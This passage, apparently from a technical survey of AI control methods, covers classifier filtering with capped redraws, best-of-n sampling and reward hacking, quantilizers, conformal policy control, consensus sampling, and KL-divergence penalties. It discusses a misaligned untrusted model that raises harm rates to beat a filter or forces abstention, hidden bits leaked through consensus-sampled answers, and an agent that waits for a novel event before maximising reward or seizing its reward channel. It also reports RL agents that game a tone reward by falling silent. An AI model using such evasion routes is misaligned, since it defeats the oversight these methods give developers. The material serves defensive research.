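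Ziegler and colleagues estimated how often their filtered system would produce an injury on ordinary prompts. The system redraws until the classifier accepts a snippet, so every prompt yields one output. The test set had only one draw per prompt, so it contained few accepted snippets from prompts where the classifier rejects most draws. To correct for this, the team drew 100 more continuations per prompt to estimate its acceptance rate, and weighted each prompt by the inverse of that rate. This gave 2.2 injuries per 100,000 outputs, close to the 2.7 that the formula gives. The margin of error ran from 0 to 5.6, and the team thought even that was probably too narrow, because one unseen miss on a heavily weighted prompt would raise the estimate substantially.

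The classifier rejected about 25 percent of random snippets but 50 to 60 percent of the continuations that the generator proposed during filtering. The two figures would be about the same if all prompts were alike, so the gap means that a minority of difficult prompts used up a large share of the draws.

### Capping the number of draws

A low cap on the number of draws keeps the system from sampling until the classifier accepts a harmful output. With at most N draws, the system uses the fallback policy for a share (1 − a)^N of requests and returns a harmful output for a share (hm/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N). Iyengar derives the equivalent formula for correct answers.

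The probability that a draw is both harmful and accepted is at most m, so N draws give a harmful result on at most a fraction N × m of requests. This upper limit holds for any harm rate, including 100%. The table applies these formulas to the same classifier.

| Cap on draws | Harmful result when 99% of outputs are harmful | Fallback when 99% of outputs are harmful | Fallback when 2.45% are harmful |
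|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 99.2% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.24% | 97.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.78% | 92% | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 43% | practically none |

Capping the number of samples at three reduces harmful results on the worst prompts from 9.7 to 0.24 percent of requests, while ordinary prompts rarely need the fallback. On the worst prompts, the system accepts an output only 2.5 percent of the time, and 9.7 percent of accepted outputs are harmful, the same share as without the cap. All the improvement comes from using the fallback more often, so the cap improves safety only if the fallback is safe, which in medicine it often is not.

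A cap of one attempt is too strict for many tasks. Iyengar studied an AI agent that fixes software bugs and a language model that checks its fixes. With one attempt per bug, accepting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the checker rejected some good fixes and the agent couldn't try again. This measure treats a missing fix the same as a bad one, so a designer who considers bad fixes worse would accept some of that loss.

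### What a run of rejections reveals

In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris observed that if the classifier rejects 99 continuations of a prompt and then accepts the hundredth, there is perhaps an unusually high chance that the classifier is wrong. Because the prompt's harm rate is unknown, each rejection is evidence that the rate is high, which makes a later acceptance more suspect. If the rate were known, an output accepted on the hundredth draw would be no more suspect than one accepted on the first.

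Suppose 99 percent of prompts are calm and lead to harmful outputs 1 percent of the time, while the other 1 percent are violent and lead to harmful outputs 99 percent of the time. With Redwood's error rates, the classifier rejects a draw about 25 percent of the time on a calm prompt and 99 percent of the time on a violent one. After five rejections in a row, the probability that the prompt is violent rises from 1 to 90 percent. An output accepted on the first draw has a 1 in 46,000 chance of being harmful. That chance is just under 1 percent for an output accepted on the sixth draw and 9 percent for one accepted on the tenth.

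The rule that sets the threshold can also set the cap on draws. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should return an accepted output only when its chance of being harmful is below 1 percent. In the example, the system should stop after six draws, because an output accepted on the seventh has a 2.8 percent chance of being harmful.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same effect in programming. Language models wrote 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The system submitted the first solution that passed the standard tests, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed whether it was correct. The share of wrong submissions rose with the number of attempts. The models solved easy problems in the first few attempts, and wrong solutions were more likely to pass on the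 problems that remained. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even with free computation. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

Shlegeris also proposed making the classifier stricter as rejections accumulate. Suppose its scores are accurate for the average prompt, where 2.45 percent of outputs are harmful, and a run of rejections suggests that the true rate on the current prompt is nearer 50 percent. The odds of harm at any given score are then about 40 times as high. To keep the actual risk the same, the system would have to lower its threshold from Redwood's 0.0018 to about 0.000045. This correction is probably too large, because the classifier's input includes the prompt, so its scores may already reflect some of the danger. The system that Ziegler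 and colleagues tested kept a single threshold throughout.

A stricter threshold reduces the remaining risk only if it cuts the share of harmful outputs accepted, m, by a larger proportion than the share of harmless outputs accepted, 1 − f, because the risk depends on m/(1 − f). Some injuries may get the lowest possible scores because the classifier fails to recognize them at all. Lowering the threshold then shrinks 1 − f but leaves m unchanged. If the share of harmless outputs accepted fell from 75.5 to 10 percent with no change in m, the risk on a prompt with a 90 percent harm rate would rise from about 1 percent to nearly 7 percent. A low cap does not raise the risk in this way, so it is safer than a stricter threshold when nobody has tested the classifier at very strict thresholds.

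### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the draws for a prompt are independent and that the miss rate is the same on every prompt. Fresh samples from the same model and prompt are independent. If the model is set to give its single most likely answer, it repeats the same output, so one false alarm blocks the prompt permanently. Independence also fails if the untrusted model revises its output in response to a rejection by the classifier. Later drafts are then partly adapted to the classifier, and a miss rate measured on ordinary outputs may understate the miss rate on those drafts.

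The second assumption is much less realistic. For some kinds of prompt, half the outputs might be harmful and the classifier might miss half of those. About 40 percent of accepted outputs would then be harmful, and a cap of three would do almost nothing, because N × m would be above 1. A test could easily fail to reveal this. If such prompts supplied only 1 in 600 of the harmful test outputs, they would by themselves produce an average miss rate of about 2 in 2,447.

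Real checkers have blind spots of this kind and often share them. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, and a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing a single verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for wrong answers and from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for correct ones, so m/(1 − f) became slightly worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the system's accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. A forecast that used one average error rate for all the science questions had predicted about twice that gain.

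A checker from a different model family is less likely to share the generator's mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares 37 models on nine benchmarks and finds that models check answers from other families more effectively.

The miss rate also depends on the generator. On HumanEval, the standard tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o, according to Iyengar. GPT-4o's accepted programs were still more reliable, as Stroebl and colleagues had found for stronger models generally, because it wrote far fewer wrong programs. But the miss rate measured on Vicuna would underestimate the rate for GPT-4o by a factor of about 20. For checkers that give a score, resetting the threshold may solve the problem. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed a larger share of a stronger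 generator's wrong answers than of a weaker one's. The difference disappeared after Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed.

If the untrusted model is misaligned, it may also control the harm rate. If it makes every output harmful on a chosen prompt, a filter without a cap is certain to return a harmful output eventually. A cap still limits the risk to N × m, but m must be the miss rate on the outputs this model produces, which may be far higher than the rate testers measured.

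### Taking the best-scored of several outputs

In *best-of-n sampling*, a system draws a fixed number n of outputs and returns the one with the best score, rather than the first acceptable one. The scorer is usually a reward model, but it could also be a classifier that picks the output with the lowest harm score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

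Best-of-n sampling is riskier than it looks, because the top-scoring output in a large sample may have a mistakenly high score. If 1 output in 10,000 is harmful but gets a perfect score, a filter that accepts 75 percent of outputs returns such an output about once in 7,500 requests, no matter how many samples it draws. Best-of-n returns one whenever the sample contains it, which happens on 1 percent of requests when n is 100 and on 63 percent when n is 10,000.

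The same thing can happen to average quality. If all possible outputs are ranked by score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and each output's true value equals its rank, except that the top 1 percent are worthless outputs scored highly by mistake, then the average value of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n + 1). This is 0.49 for a single draw, rises to 0.81 at n = 10, and falls to 0.36 at n = 100, which is worse than not selecting. This rise and fall is called *over-optimisation* or reward hacking.

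Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item most. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, as the number of sampled responses n grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. To test this, they used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality and trained small reward models to imitate its preferences, in some cases with 25 percent of the training labels corrupted. The small models then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In the runs with over-optimisation, true quality rose with n and then fell, while the small model's scores kept rising.

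A label error rate of 25 percent is realistic, since human raters disagree about that often. Dubois and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), found that with that much noise, best-of-n got worse once n was above 16. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model can get worse beyond a critical n. They also observed a decline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

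#### Whether the filtered policy is safer

Accepting any output above a threshold avoids some of this, because the number of draws no longer affects which outputs the system accepts. In the example where the top 1 percent is worthless, a filter that accepts the top 10 percent needs 10 draws and returns outputs worth 0.85 on average, compared with 0.81 for best-of-10. But a filter that accepts only the top 1 percent returns nothing of value, because a very strict threshold selects for the scorer's errors, as a large n does.

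Dorner and colleagues make this comparison exact for tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. They use the scorer's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves. The curve is concave if answers with higher scores are never less likely to be correct. With a concave curve, the filter is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws, and more draws never reduce the accuracy of either method. Over-optimisation can therefore occur only if the curve is not concave. As the number of draws grows without limit, both methods approach the same accuracy, which depends only on how well the scorer separates right from wrong among the highest-scoring answers.

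That limit is hard to predict from results with a few draws. Dorner and colleagues prove that scorers with nearly identical results with few draws can be anywhere from useless to perfect with many. On GSM8K, the scorers Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B gave the same accuracy with few draws but clearly different accuracy with more. A developer who tests a filter at a mild threshold therefore cannot assume that it will keep improving at a strict one.

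Best-of-n can still be the better choice when the scorer is good. Iyengar compared a score that combines many checkers with the verdicts of individual language models. On competition mathematics problems, the top-scored answer was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for picking any answer that the language models accepted. On GPQA, the top-scored answer was right about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent when using a single verdict from one language model. Choosing the right method would have required testing both on labelled examples from the task.

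#### Reducing over-optimisation

One remedy is to filter outputs before ranking them. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports that learned scorers overrate programs that look right but contain basic errors, such as the wrong division operator. A filter that needed little compute removed many of these programs before ranking, which the scorer had placed about 31 ranks too high on average.

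Khalaf and colleagues either choose n near the value where true quality peaks or select at random, favouring outputs with higher scores. In the random version, the system picks output i with probability proportional to e^(λsᵢ), where sᵢ is the output's score. A λ of zero ignores the scores, and a very large λ amounts to best-of-n. In one test, the scorer misjudged only the 5 percent of outputs it scored highest, and a well-chosen λ gave about 10 percent more true quality than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Choosing n or λ this way requires a sample of outputs with reliable judgements of their true quality.

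Choosing n by testing a sample of outputs works for average quality but not for rare catastrophes, which a sample of a few thousand will probably not contain. The value of n that maximises average quality may therefore be far too high for safety. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work found that combining several scorers reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it.

Huang and colleagues propose a form of sampling that penalises making any output much more likely than it was under the original generator. They prove that its performance does not decline as the number of draws grows, and in their GSM8K experiments its accuracy held up where best-of-n's fell. They also prove that, in the worst case, any selection method falls short of the ideal policy by at least ¼√(Cε²), where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the generator's outputs and C measures how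 much more likely the ideal policy makes its outputs than the generator does. More draws cannot reduce that shortfall, so past a certain point only a more accurate scorer or a generator that produces good outputs more often can improve results.

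## Limiting a model to what a trusted model might also have said

Filtering and best-of-n sampling both need a scorer that can recognise harm. Another way to restrain an untrusted model uses a trusted model's probabilities instead. A language model can calculate how likely it would have been to write any text, including another model's, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token. The system can therefore withhold outputs that the trusted model would almost never have written, even if nobody can see what is wrong with them.

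The guarantee comes from a short lemma. Let T(y) be the probability that the trusted policy gives output y, and P(y) the probability that the deployed system gives it. Suppose that P(y) ≤ β × T(y) for every y. Adding up both sides over any set H of harmful outputs gives

P(H) = Σ P(y) ≤ β × Σ T(y) = β × T(H)

The system is at most β times as likely as the trusted model to produce an output in H, the set of harmful outputs. The bound holds for any H, so it covers kinds of harm that nobody has thought of or could detect. If the trusted model writes a lethal prescription once in a million requests, a system with β = 200 does so at most once in 5,000. Protection for every possible H requires the condition to hold for each individual output, because H might contain just one.

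The same bound limits good outputs. The strong model writes the prescription with probability 0.02 and the trusted model writes it with probability 0.0001. With β = 10, the system can therefore give it on at most 1 request in 1,000, whether the prescription is a dangerous error or names the only drug that would cure the patient.

The lemma also gives little protection against harm that the trusted model often does itself. If a weak trusted model makes a harmful mistake on 5 percent of requests, β = 20 allows harm on all of them. The method works best against things the trusted model would almost never do, such as deliberately planting a flaw in a program.

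### Quantilizers

Suppose a designer has chosen β and has a score for how useful each output is. In a paper presented in 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked out the best policy for this case, called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the trusted policy's possible outputs by score and keeps the best ones until they make up a share q of that policy's total probability. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities. Each output it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy, apart from a small adjustment at the cut-off, and the rest are never picked, so β = 1/q.

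According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer, which samples from the top-scoring 10 percent of the trusted policy's outputs, has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the trusted policy. For a q-quantilizer the limit is 1/q times, or 100 times when q is 0.01. No other policy with the same limit gets a higher expected score. Under that limit, each output can have at most 1/q times its trusted probability, so a policy scores highest by giving the top-scoring outputs that maximum until the probabilities add up to one.

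The bound does not depend on the score, so the untrusted model can do the scoring. Even if it gave the most harmful outputs the highest scores, it could multiply the trusted policy's harm by no more than 1/q. But the trusted policy must have a reasonable chance of producing good outputs. If it would write a correct proof only once in a trillion attempts, no practical value of q will make that proof likely.

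A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests an easy approximation, drawing n outputs from a trusted model and taking the best. Output y appears among n draws with probability at most n × T(y), so best-of-n sampling from a trusted model obeys the lemma with β = n, which limits over-optimisation. In the earlier example of a rare harmful output with a perfect score, best-of-100 made that output almost 100 times as likely, about the most the lemma allows.

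MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This is because the ratios multiply. Ten decisions in a row, each with β = 2, can make a particular sequence 1,024 times as likely as under the trusted policy. A language model makes a decision at every token, and even a ratio of 1.1 per token allows a ratio of about 5 × 10²⁰ over 500 tokens. The limit must therefore apply to the whole text, or to an agent's whole course of action. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to policies that act over many steps in a simplified environment.

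Quantilizers also do badly where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. If a person's everyday decisions risk serious harm but bring benefits that outweigh it, a quantilizer that imitates those decisions may multiply the harm without keeping the benefits.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the method on three simple computer games in which the stated reward was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. Programs that maximised the stated reward exploited it in all three games. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and travel, and it fell over. Carey approximated quantilizers by training programs to imitate only the highest-scoring human games, and these imitators did better than the maximisers.

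Quantilizers did less well against programs that imitated all the human games. A 0.01-quantilizer was much better than imitation for the hopping robot, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games, one of which was pinball. Carey shows that quantilizers have the best guaranteed performance when the stated reward may greatly overstate true performance but can understate it only by a limited amount. Only pinball met this condition. The guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer, though, and a quantilizer trained on the top tenth of Carey's 380 pinball games has only 38 games to learn from.

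### Setting the limit from past data

Taylor's method leaves the choice of q, and so of β, to the designer. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose β from the trusted policy's own record. They start with a trusted policy T and an untrusted one U, which they have optimised for performance, and define a constrained policy between the two:

P(y) = min(U(y), β × T(y)) / ψ

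Here ψ is the sum of the numerator over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. A very small β gives the trusted policy, and a very large β gives the untrusted one. The table shows an invented example with three treatment plans and β = 2.

| Plan | Trusted model | Untrusted model | Constrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 90% | 10% | 33% |
| Standard antibiotic | 9.99% | 70% | 67% |
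| Unusual drug | 0.01% | 20% | 0.07% |

The constrained policy prescribes the standard antibiotic about as often as the untrusted model does, and almost never prescribes the unusual drug. The numerators add up to ψ = 0.3, and dividing by ψ raises the actual limit on the likelihood ratio from β to β/ψ, which is 6.7 here. A designer applying the lemma should use this larger limit.

The system samples from the constrained policy by *rejection sampling*. It draws an output y from the untrusted model, accepts it with probability min(1, β × T(y)/U(y)), and draws again if it rejects. This resembles the filtered policy, but acceptance depends on the two models' probabilities instead of the classifier's score. The system needs 1/ψ draws on average, or 3.3 in the example. It could instead draw from the trusted model and accept with probability min(1, U(y)/(β × T(y))). That takes β/ψ draws on average,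 which is fewer when β is below 1.

#### How the method chooses β

The method uses many past answers from the trusted policy, each recorded with its loss, for example 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 if not. To estimate the harm rate under a given β, it weights each record by P(y)/T(y). In the example, a recorded answer that prescribed the antibiotic counts 6.7 times and a referral counts 0.37 times. The method also adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest plausible weight, to allow for the next answer turning out badly.

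It then raises β in small steps from a very low value and keeps the last value before the estimated harm rate exceeds the user's risk tolerance, α. Testing every value and choosing the highest that looked safe would favour values whose risk the data underestimated by chance.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one record is swapped for another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.069.

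The proof assumes that the trusted policy's risk is no more than α, that every policy gives nonzero probability to any output the others might produce, and that requests keep coming from the same distribution. Calculating the exact weights takes too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them, and the theorem does not strictly cover the approximation. The theorem's guarantee is also an average over requests, so a system could stay within α overall while performing badly for patients with one rare condition.

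Calibration again requires someone to recognise harm and record the losses. For harm that nobody records, only the lemma's limit of β/ψ applies. Very low tolerances also require a lot of data. Even if none of n recorded answers was harmful and all the weights are equal, the imaginary record adds B/(n + 1) to the estimate. With B = 1, a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires about 100,000 records, and more if the weights differ.

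#### Three experiments

The first experiment tested a related calibration method without constraining a policy. Another model split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions into separate claims, and the method deleted those below a confidence threshold. The share of remaining claims that were false, averaged over 25 random splits of the data, stayed at or below the target at every level tested. The method kept at least as many true claims as the methods it was compared with, and often many more.

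In the second, a program chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. An artificial rule put some of the examples off limits. With the tolerance set at 20 percent, the constrained program kept its violations to that level while its predictions improved. In some cases it ended up more accurate than the unconstrained program.

The third used a language model with 14 million parameters to propose sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of molecular design. Without a constraint, more than 80 percent of the proposals soon broke the design rules. Some constrained versions with tolerances above 60 percent found slightly better designs than the unconstrained model, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations on impossible ones.

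These tolerances suit a laboratory that can throw away a failed design, but they are thousands of times higher than the rate of lethal prescriptions anyone would accept. The experiments are therefore evidence that the calibration works for common failures, but are not evidence that it works for rare ones.

### Sampling where several models agree

Prinster's method requires a policy that developers already know to be safe. They may instead have several models and good reason to think that some of them are safe, without knowing which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed a procedure for k models of which at least s are safe:

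1. The system picks one of the k models at random and draws an output y from it.
2. Each model calculates its own probability of writing y.
3. The system accepts y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.
4. After R rejections, the system abstains.

In one round, the chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. The chance of drawing and accepting y is that average times the acceptance ratio, which equals the average of the s smallest probabilities. This cannot exceed the average probability of y under the s safe models, whichever they are. The chance of a harmful output is therefore at most the average risk of the s safest models in one round, and at most R times that over R rounds. The bound holds even if the other models are hostile and coordinated.

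A round ends in acceptance with probability Z, where Z is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. The system therefore abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R.

In the simplest case, with one strong model, one trusted model and s = 1, the acceptance ratio is the smaller of the two models' probabilities divided by their average. For the prescription with probabilities 0.02 and 0.0001, the ratio is 0.0001/0.01005, or about 1 percent. Z is the overlap between the models, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never write the same thing.

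With R = 10, the method abstains on 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8 percent of requests when the overlap is 0.3, and on 0.99¹⁰ = 90 percent when it is 0.01. Raising R to 300 would reduce that 90 percent to 5 percent but loosen the limit on harm. The exact limit is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z times the risk of the safest models, where Z is the overlap. For an overlap of 0.01, this change in R would raise the limit from 9.6 to 95 times that risk.

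In this case, the accepted outputs follow the same distribution as Prinster's constrained policy with β = 1, because both are proportional to the smaller of the two probabilities. But Prinster's system keeps drawing until it accepts an output, so the real limit β/ψ may become very large when the models rarely agree. Consensus sampling stops after R rounds, which keeps the limit at R or below.

With two models and s = 1, a hostile model can force the system to abstain by giving almost no probability to anything the trusted model would write. A majority of safe models prevents this if their output distributions overlap. For example, if two of three models are safe and their overlap is at least 0.2, the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, or about 35 percent for R = 10, whatever the third model does.

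Kalai and colleagues think the method is best suited to guarding against misalignment. Safe models should be extremely unlikely to pursue a hostile goal, so multiplying that small probability by 10 is tolerable. The method may protect less against attacks by users, because some prompts that defeat one model's safety training also defeat many others. The bound also applies to only one request at a time. A hostile model can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information through each answer, which is about 3.5 bits for R = 10. Over 1,000 answers, that could add up to about 3,500 bits.

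The experiments so far are small. In one, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a number in its pictures, a harm that inspection may not detect. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned none on 30 prompts. It abstained on 37 percent of the prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. But the other two sources were the same model, so their overlap was complete, and the source that hid numbers was easy to exclude because it gave zero probability to their pictures. With 30 prompts, the true rate of bad pictures could be as high as 12 percent.

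#### Why long texts overlap so little

Two safe models trained separately may have almost no overlap on a long answer, because small differences in style accumulate. If one model writes "therefore" 60 percent of the time and "so" 40 percent, and another does the reverse, their overlap on a single choice is 0.8. After 100 independent choices of this kind, it is about 0.04, and after 500 it is about 6 in a million. A system with R = 10 would then abstain on almost every request, even though both models are safe and would give the same advice.

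Real models may diverge more slowly than this. Once a text has followed one punctuation style for a few paragraphs, both models will probably predict more of the same style. But earlier experiments that Kalai and colleagues cite found little overlap between language models trained by identical methods.

Overlap is much higher for short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest having the large models write only short hints and letting a small trusted model write the answer. They also suggest sampling from the small model and keeping only outputs that pass a quality test, for example only valid proofs of a theorem. Both ideas are untested. They would increase overlap by giving up some of the strong model's freedom, which may be what makes it useful.

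#### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, which always gives an answer. If the system rejects all R candidates, it goes back to those with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. From these it returns the one with the largest total probability under the models outside the s lowest. This adds a term to the limit on harm:

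R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that an output chosen in this last step is harmful. The paper treats the extra term as negligible for large R, which is reasonable only if Z is not tiny. With Z = 0.01 and R = 10, 90 percent of answers come from the last step, and the bound says almost nothing about them.

The reported results look better than they are because they count an abstention as a failure. In simulations with artificial unsafe models, the new method raised the share of requests answered by a safe model from 12.6 to 77.4 percent on average, but ordinary consensus sampling had abstained on 75.8 percent of requests. The share answered by an unsafe model also nearly doubled, from 11.7 to 22.6 percent. The new method is therefore an improvement if abstaining is as bad as using an unsafe model's answer, but worse if abstaining is harmless.

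If the designer knows which model is trusted, a simpler option is to let that model answer after R rejections. The total risk is then at most R + 1 times the trusted model's, and the user always gets an answer. If the overlap is tiny, nearly all answers will come from the trusted model, so the user gains little from the strong one.

### Penalising average divergence from an imitation

Developers already use a looser limit of this kind when they train language models with reinforcement learning. They penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*:

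KL(P‖T) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y)/T(y))

The KL divergence of a new policy from a reference policy is the average logarithm of their likelihood ratio over the new policy's outputs, measured in nats. Limiting this average is a much weaker constraint than limiting every ratio. If the reference policy does something catastrophic once in a billion times, capping every ratio at e¹⁰, or about 22,000, would keep the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 45,000. Limiting the KL divergence to 10 nats, which applies the same cap only to the average log ratio, would let that chance rise to about one half.

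*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of penalties that ranges from the KL divergence to a penalty that depends only on the largest ratio between the untrusted and trusted models' probabilities for the same output. Training with the latter produces something close to a quantilizer.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate a trusted agent, as a language model is trained to imitate human writers, rather than the agent itself. Training pushes the model to give high probability to what the agent does, but does much less to rule out what the agent would never do.

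Suppose a doctor never prescribes a certain drug, but the imitation prescribes it on 0.5 percent of requests because its training data did not exclude the possibility. The imitation's divergence from the doctor, by the measure used in training, is only 0.005 nats. A new policy that prescribes the drug as often as the imitation does has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the doctor. Capping every likelihood ratio does not solve this problem, because the lemma then limits harm to β times the imitation's rate, rather than β times the doctor's rate, which is zero.

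#### The argument from new situations

Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap is widest in new situations. They analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that the person will go on behaving as usual. Another is that the person will do so only until some unprecedented event E, and will then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both hypotheses have made the same predictions so far, so past data cannot separate them.

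If the second program is Δ bits longer than the first, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times as large. An agent can therefore wait for E and then switch to maximising its reward, adding only roughly Δ bits of divergence in total. If Δ is 30 bits, the agent adds about 21 nats over its lifetime. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect and that getting nearly maximal reward therefore tends to involve bad behaviour, such as taking control of the reward itself.

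More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. This happens extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The unmodified Mixtral model played the student and served as the reference policy. The agent could diverge from the reference policy by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation.

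Agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides had fallen silent, the reference model assigned a high probability to further silence, so the agents used most of their budget on the first few empty turns and very little after that. Agents with a budget of 10 nats did the same with only moderate success. In comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the unmodified model better than the 20-nat agents 89 percent of the time and better than the 10-nat agents 85 percent of the time.

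In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch total divergence rather than divergence per token. They also doubt that the teacher kept silent like this in even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from, which suggests that the agents had moved further from real people than from Mixtral's imitation of them.

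The experiment supports one step of the argument, that optimisation can find simple behaviour that an imitation of people allows but those people would rarely show. The behaviour in this case was silence, which is harmless, and the experiment does not show that a capable agent would wait for a new event and then act against its developers.

#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It keeps every reasonably plausible hypothesis about the person it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. Suppose it is imitating a doctor, and one plausible hypothesis gives drug A a probability of 0.9 and drug B 0.1, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator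 prescribes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.7.

If the imitator keeps the true description of the doctor among its hypotheses, it never gives an action more probability than the doctor would. Any limit relative to the imitator, whether on the average divergence or on every likelihood ratio, then holds at least as strictly relative to the doctor. The imitator can keep the true description with any desired confidence by discarding fewer hypotheses, but it will then ask for help more often. Earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the probability of asking falls towards zero over time.

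Nobody can yet build this imitator, because considering every hypothesis takes too much computation. A group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every hypothesis that matters. If all the models were wrong in the same way about what the doctor might do, the lowest probability any of them gave to a dangerous drug could still be too high.

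## Falling back when actions have lasting effects

An imitator that asks a person for help can wait for the answer only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. A chatbot can usually wait. If the classifier rejects its answer, the system can refuse or pass the question to another model, and the only harm comes from the user not having an answer. A car travelling at 20 metres per second has no equivalent of refusing, because it keeps moving even if its controller stops sending commands.

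Software agents can get into the same position. Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records from an old database table to a new one, deleting each original after copying it. After 600,000 records, the classifier rejects the next command. If the agent just stops, a billing program that reads the old table will miss 600,000 customers, and one that reads the new table will miss 400,000. Before the agent starts, the system needs a fallback that can lead from the state in which the agent stopped to a safe one.

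### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades. In the *Simplex architecture*, introduced by Sha and colleagues, an unverified *primary controller* runs the machine because it performs well. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to a simpler, verified *backup controller* before the machine reaches a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe. The primary controller corresponds to an untrusted policy and the backup to a trusted one.

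The monitor cannot wait for something to go wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore needs to know the *recoverable region*, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define as the largest set of states with two properties:

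- no state in the set is unsafe;
- from any state in the set, the backup's next action leads to another state in the set.

A machine inside the region when the backup takes over will therefore stay inside it. The monitor lets the primary controller's command through if the machine will still be in the region at the next check, and otherwise switches to the backup.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at v = 20 m/s, and the backup brakes at a = 5 m/s². The car stops after v²/(2a) = 40 metres, so at this speed the recoverable region begins 40 metres from the wall. If the monitor checks every half second, the car travels 10 metres between checks. A car that is 45 metres away at one check will be 35 metres away at the next, which is too close to stop. So the monitor must switch to the backup at 50 metres.

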